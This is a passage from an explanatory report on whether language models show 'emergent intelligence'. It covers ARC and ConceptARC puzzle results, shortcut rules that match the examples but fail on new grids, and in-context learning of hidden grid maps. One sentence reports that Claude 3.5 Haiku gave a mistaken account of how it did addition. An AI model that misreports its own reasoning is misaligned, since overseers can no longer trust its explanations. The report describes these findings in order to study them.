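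The evidence from chess supports coarse-graining more than it undermines it. Experts remember positions from real games much better than novices, but this advantage largely disappears for random positions. The natural explanation is that experts see groups of pieces where novices see individual ones, and random positions don't contain the familiar groups. A coarse-graining fails when the detail it discards matters, just as temperature describes a hundred particles poorly. Experts who use coarse-grainings suited to a limited domain should therefore be brittle outside it. This brittleness does count against the claim that people adapt those coarse-grainings broadly.

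Similarly, the theory that discoveries come from trial and error concerns how people find ideas. The inverse-square law is just as compact if its discoverer was lucky. It took very few people to discover the law, and teachers can now explain it in minutes. Krakauer and colleagues stress this ease of communication. Gick and Holyoak's experiment gives an example, since a sentence of advice was enough to change what most participants could do.

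An archipelago would face the same difficulty as the participants without a hint, because something has to decide which module should handle a new problem. If that component can match a tumour problem to a story about a fortress, it already has a general idea that covers both, and the islands are not really separate. If it can't, the system will miss distant analogies, as people often do. Kilov can accept these misses, since he argues that a system with human limitations can still be intelligent.

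Most of this disagreement is about how high to set the standard, because Kilov grants that the inverse-square law is a case of emergent intelligence. Krakauer and colleagues could answer him by treating emergent intelligence as a matter of degree. People would then have some of it, and the question would be how much language models have compared with people rather than with an ideal reasoner.

### Puzzles that give only a few examples

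Krakauer and colleagues cite the AI researcher François Chollet as holding a similar view of intelligence. In 2019 he defined it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew and how much practice it had. By this definition, someone who learns to solve a new kind of puzzle from three examples shows more intelligence than someone who needs thousands to do equally well.

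Chollet designed a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to go with the definition. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The tasks require only basic knowledge that people share, for example about objects, numbers and simple geometry.

A good score on ARC would be evidence of Chollet's kind of efficiency, but it wouldn't establish emergent intelligence, which also requires the solver to use coarse-grainings internally. A model might reach the right grid through a rule that happens to fit the examples and would fail elsewhere. *PotARCin* (2026) treats each ARC task as a small skill and points out that the usual test covers only one use of it, producing the output grid, so the test can miss gaps that related questions would expose.

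Scores have improved greatly. The best entry in a 2024 competition solved about 54% of the tasks. Soon afterwards, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that works through long intermediate steps before it answers, solved 76% of a different set of tasks at low effort and 88% at high effort.

Mitchell, a co-author of the 2025 criterion, has been testing whether such success comes from the intended ideas. Her group uses ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) reported that the gap between models and people was still large. Another test from that period used letter-string puzzles, such as "If 'abc' changes to 'abd', what should 'ijk' change to?" Webb and colleagues found that GPT-3 did as well as people. Other researchers, including Lewis and Mitchell,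 then altered the problems in ways that didn't trouble people, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse.

By 2025, the best models matched people on ConceptARC when they received the grids as text. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three reasoning models to produce each grid and state the rule they had used, then judged whether the rule captured the intended idea. One puzzle required removing the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

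| Solver | Correct grids | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

The gap between people and models may be smaller than the last column suggests. For about 19% of the correct grids that people produced, their rules were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of these rules had been unintended or wrong, the human figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, and people's rules also mentioned objects and shapes more often, while the models' rules mentioned cells, rows and numbers. However, people saw images and the models read numbers, so some of the difference may come from the format. Beger and colleagues did not test people on the numerical version.

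A model's stated rule is also imperfect evidence of how it reached its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, gave a mistaken account of how it did addition. In this study, though, the grid followed from the stated rule in more than 90% of the cases the team checked.

When the models received images, they often found the intended rule but failed to apply it correctly. o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the tasks but produced the right grid for only 29%. Accuracy can therefore underestimate how well a model grasps the rules, and it can overestimate this when the model uses a shortcut. Scores also depend on the tools available to the model. Access to Python raised o3's accuracy on images from 5.6% to 29.2%, because the model could use existing software to read the grids.

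Developers have since released newer models, and puzzles public since 2023 may have entered their training data. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, therefore generated 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids. The researchers tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the results don't describe the best commercial systems. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test grids. It solved at least one of the ten grids for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%.

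If the model had the same 63.5% chance on every grid, it would get all ten right for only about 1% of the puzzles. So it seems to have found a reliable rule for some of them. For the rest, it may have found a rule that covered only some cases, or found the right rule but made mistakes applying it. Even a solver that knew every rule but got one grid in twenty wrong would get all ten right for only about 60% of the puzzles.

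The same paper also offers some evidence about internal variables. Mondorf and colleagues recorded the activations of Qwen3.5-27B after it had read a puzzle's three examples. They measured how often the activations for two puzzles that require the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, were closer together than those for two puzzles that require different operations. Chance would give 50%. The figure rose to 73.4% in the middle layers, and was still 71.6% when the comparison was restricted to puzzles that looked alike. Puzzles that shared one of the 16 concepts were less clearly grouped, at 64.5%.

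A few operations that recur across many puzzles are a promising candidate for what Krakauer and colleagues mean by reusing a few ideas. But Mondorf and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, and they say the link to behaviour is only a correlation. One way to test whether the model uses the grouping would be to move a puzzle's activations from the "recolour" group towards the "remove" group and check whether the model now removes the object.

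### Learning from a sentence and learning from examples

Krakauer and colleagues cite *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (Courellis, Minxha and colleagues, 2024) to show that human understanding can reorganise a brain efficiently. In the study's tasks, people learn two sets of pairings between arbitrary symbols. For example, A might go with X and B with Y in one context, and A with Y and B with X in the other. Someone who understands this needs to see only one pairing, A with Y, to know which context applies and that B now goes with X. A single variable, the context, replaces the list of separate pairings.

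According to Krakauer and colleagues, monkeys and people can both learn this by trial and error, and a large population of neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, then represents the context. They report that people can reach the same arrangement in minutes if someone explains the task. They conclude that an effective theory made of psychological ideas can change the structure of a neural network.

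Courellis and colleagues recorded individual neurons in neurosurgical patients, so the comparison with monkeys must rest on other experiments. In a later dissertation, Courellis (2025) found that the state of certain frontal cortex neurons just after an instruction predicts how much a person's performance suffers when switching tasks. This fits the idea that words quickly change the state of the relevant neurons. But before the minutes of instruction, a person has had years to learn a language and the idea of a rule that depends on context.

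Krakauer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated this "instruction-mediated emergence" in a language model. The nearest evidence comes from giving a model examples rather than instructions. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025), Park, Lee and colleagues placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "bird" on a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a long list of words produced by stepping at random between neighbours on the grid, without showing it the grid itself.

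After enough steps, the model's activations for the 16 words formed a grid like the hidden one. Park and colleagues measured this with the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between neighbouring words:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2.$$

Here $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. The energy fell as the list grew longer and reached its minimum shortly before the model rapidly improved at naming a valid next word.

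The prompt did not completely replace what the model had learned in training. When the researchers put the days of the week in a scrambled order on a ring, the two directions in which the activations varied most still reflected the ordinary order of the days. The new order appeared in the next two directions. The model still followed the new order once the prompt included enough examples of it.

A map can appear in the activations without the model having worked one out. The previous-token heads described earlier add information about the preceding word to each word's activations. On a random walk, the preceding word is always a neighbour, so over many steps the average activations of neighbours such as "apple" and "bird" would become more alike, even if no part of the network represented the whole grid. However, Park and colleagues found in a preliminary experiment that changing the activations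 along the two main directions affected the model's ability to name valid next words, so the arrangement is probably not just a by-product. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) makes such copying less useful by assigning several words to each place on the hidden map and having the walk show one of them at random.

The more important question for emergent intelligence is whether the model can use the new structure to solve a different problem. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, reproduced the effect in four open-weight models and then tested this. After the random walk, the prompt gave up to ten examples of a new rule, such as matching each word with the word two places below it on the grid, and the model had to apply the rule to another word.

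The models mostly failed, with the best results at about 40%, on the smallest grid. The hidden map was also less distinct in the activations for words in the new examples than for the same words in the walk. Lepori and colleagues call such representations inert, because they are present in the activations but unavailable for the new task. Four commercial reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better on words arranged in a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

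The models did much better when the prompt listed every word with its coordinates. Some open-weight models then scored above 75% on the smallest grid, and the two Gemini models tested made almost no mistakes. For a grid of 16 words, 16 short statements worked much better than a random walk of 1,500 tokens, so the rule itself was not what the models had found hard.

The comparison shows how examples and instructions differ. A random walk conveys the map only through which words follow one another, so the model has to discover that there is a grid and then work out where each word goes. A list of coordinates describes the same map in terms the model already knows, so it only has to match 16 words to their positions. Verbal instruction probably helps people for the same reason.

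These experiments come close to the demonstration that Krakauer and colleagues asked for. Park and colleagues measured how examples rearrange the activations, and Lepori and colleagues measured how a description improves the answers. To match the human study, one would give a model only the description and check whether its activations take on the same arrangement as after a long walk. One would then alter that arrangement and check whether the answers to the new problem change accordingly. If both happened, a few sentences would have produced an internal variable that otherwise takes many examples to form and that the model can use for more than one task.

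### Three kinds of "less"

Krakauer and colleagues describe intelligent solutions as compact, quick to learn and energy-efficient, but a solution can have one of these properties without the others. "Less" might therefore mean fewer variables, fewer examples, or less energy and money.

Even in ordinary arithmetic, using fewer ideas can take more effort. Someone who knows only how to add can work out 7 × 8 by adding 8 seven times, while someone who has memorised the multiplication table has more to store but answers at once. Kilov's chess experts likewise remember an enormous number of patterns and can therefore find a good move quickly. A mathematician who derives everything from a few axioms has less to remember but needs more steps to reach a result.

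The systems in this report and the studies above show several other combinations:

| System | What it uses little of | What it uses a lot of |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Energy and internal variables | The designers' effort, since it can't learn a new method |
| OthelloGPT | Variables: a board of 64 squares stands in for the game so far | Examples: 20 million synthetic games |
| o3 on ARC | Examples: a few for each task | Computation: the high-effort setting raised its score from 76% to 88% |
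| A small model trained on 24 examples per puzzle | Weights: 18 million | Examples: eight times as many as the large models received |

The last row comes from Mondorf and colleagues, who trained a small network called VARC from scratch on their new puzzles. With the usual three examples for each puzzle, it got 17.6% of the test grids right. With 24 examples it got 77.4%, more than any of the large reasoning models, which saw only three. Qwen3.5-27B has about 1,500 times as many weights as VARC. So a small network can do better than a much larger one with more examples, and a large one can manage with fewer examples by using much more computation for each answer.

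The number of weights in a model is a different quantity from its number of effective variables. GPT-J has 6 billion weights, but nine quantities can largely replace the activations it uses to represent a number. A smaller network could represent numbers less compactly. The number of effective variables is also harder to measure than the number of examples or the electricity a computer uses.

Which system looks efficient also depends on how much of its earlier preparation is counted. Qwen3.5-27B needs only three examples of a new puzzle because it trained beforehand on a vast amount of text. People need few examples partly because they have years of experience with objects and language, and perhaps because evolution prepared them for it. Chollet's definition tries to correct for this by accounting for prior knowledge and practice. Krakauer and colleagues compare the few minutes a person needs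 to understand an instruction with the long training of a monkey, but anyone comparing a person with a language model would also have to decide whether to include the person's education and the model's training run.
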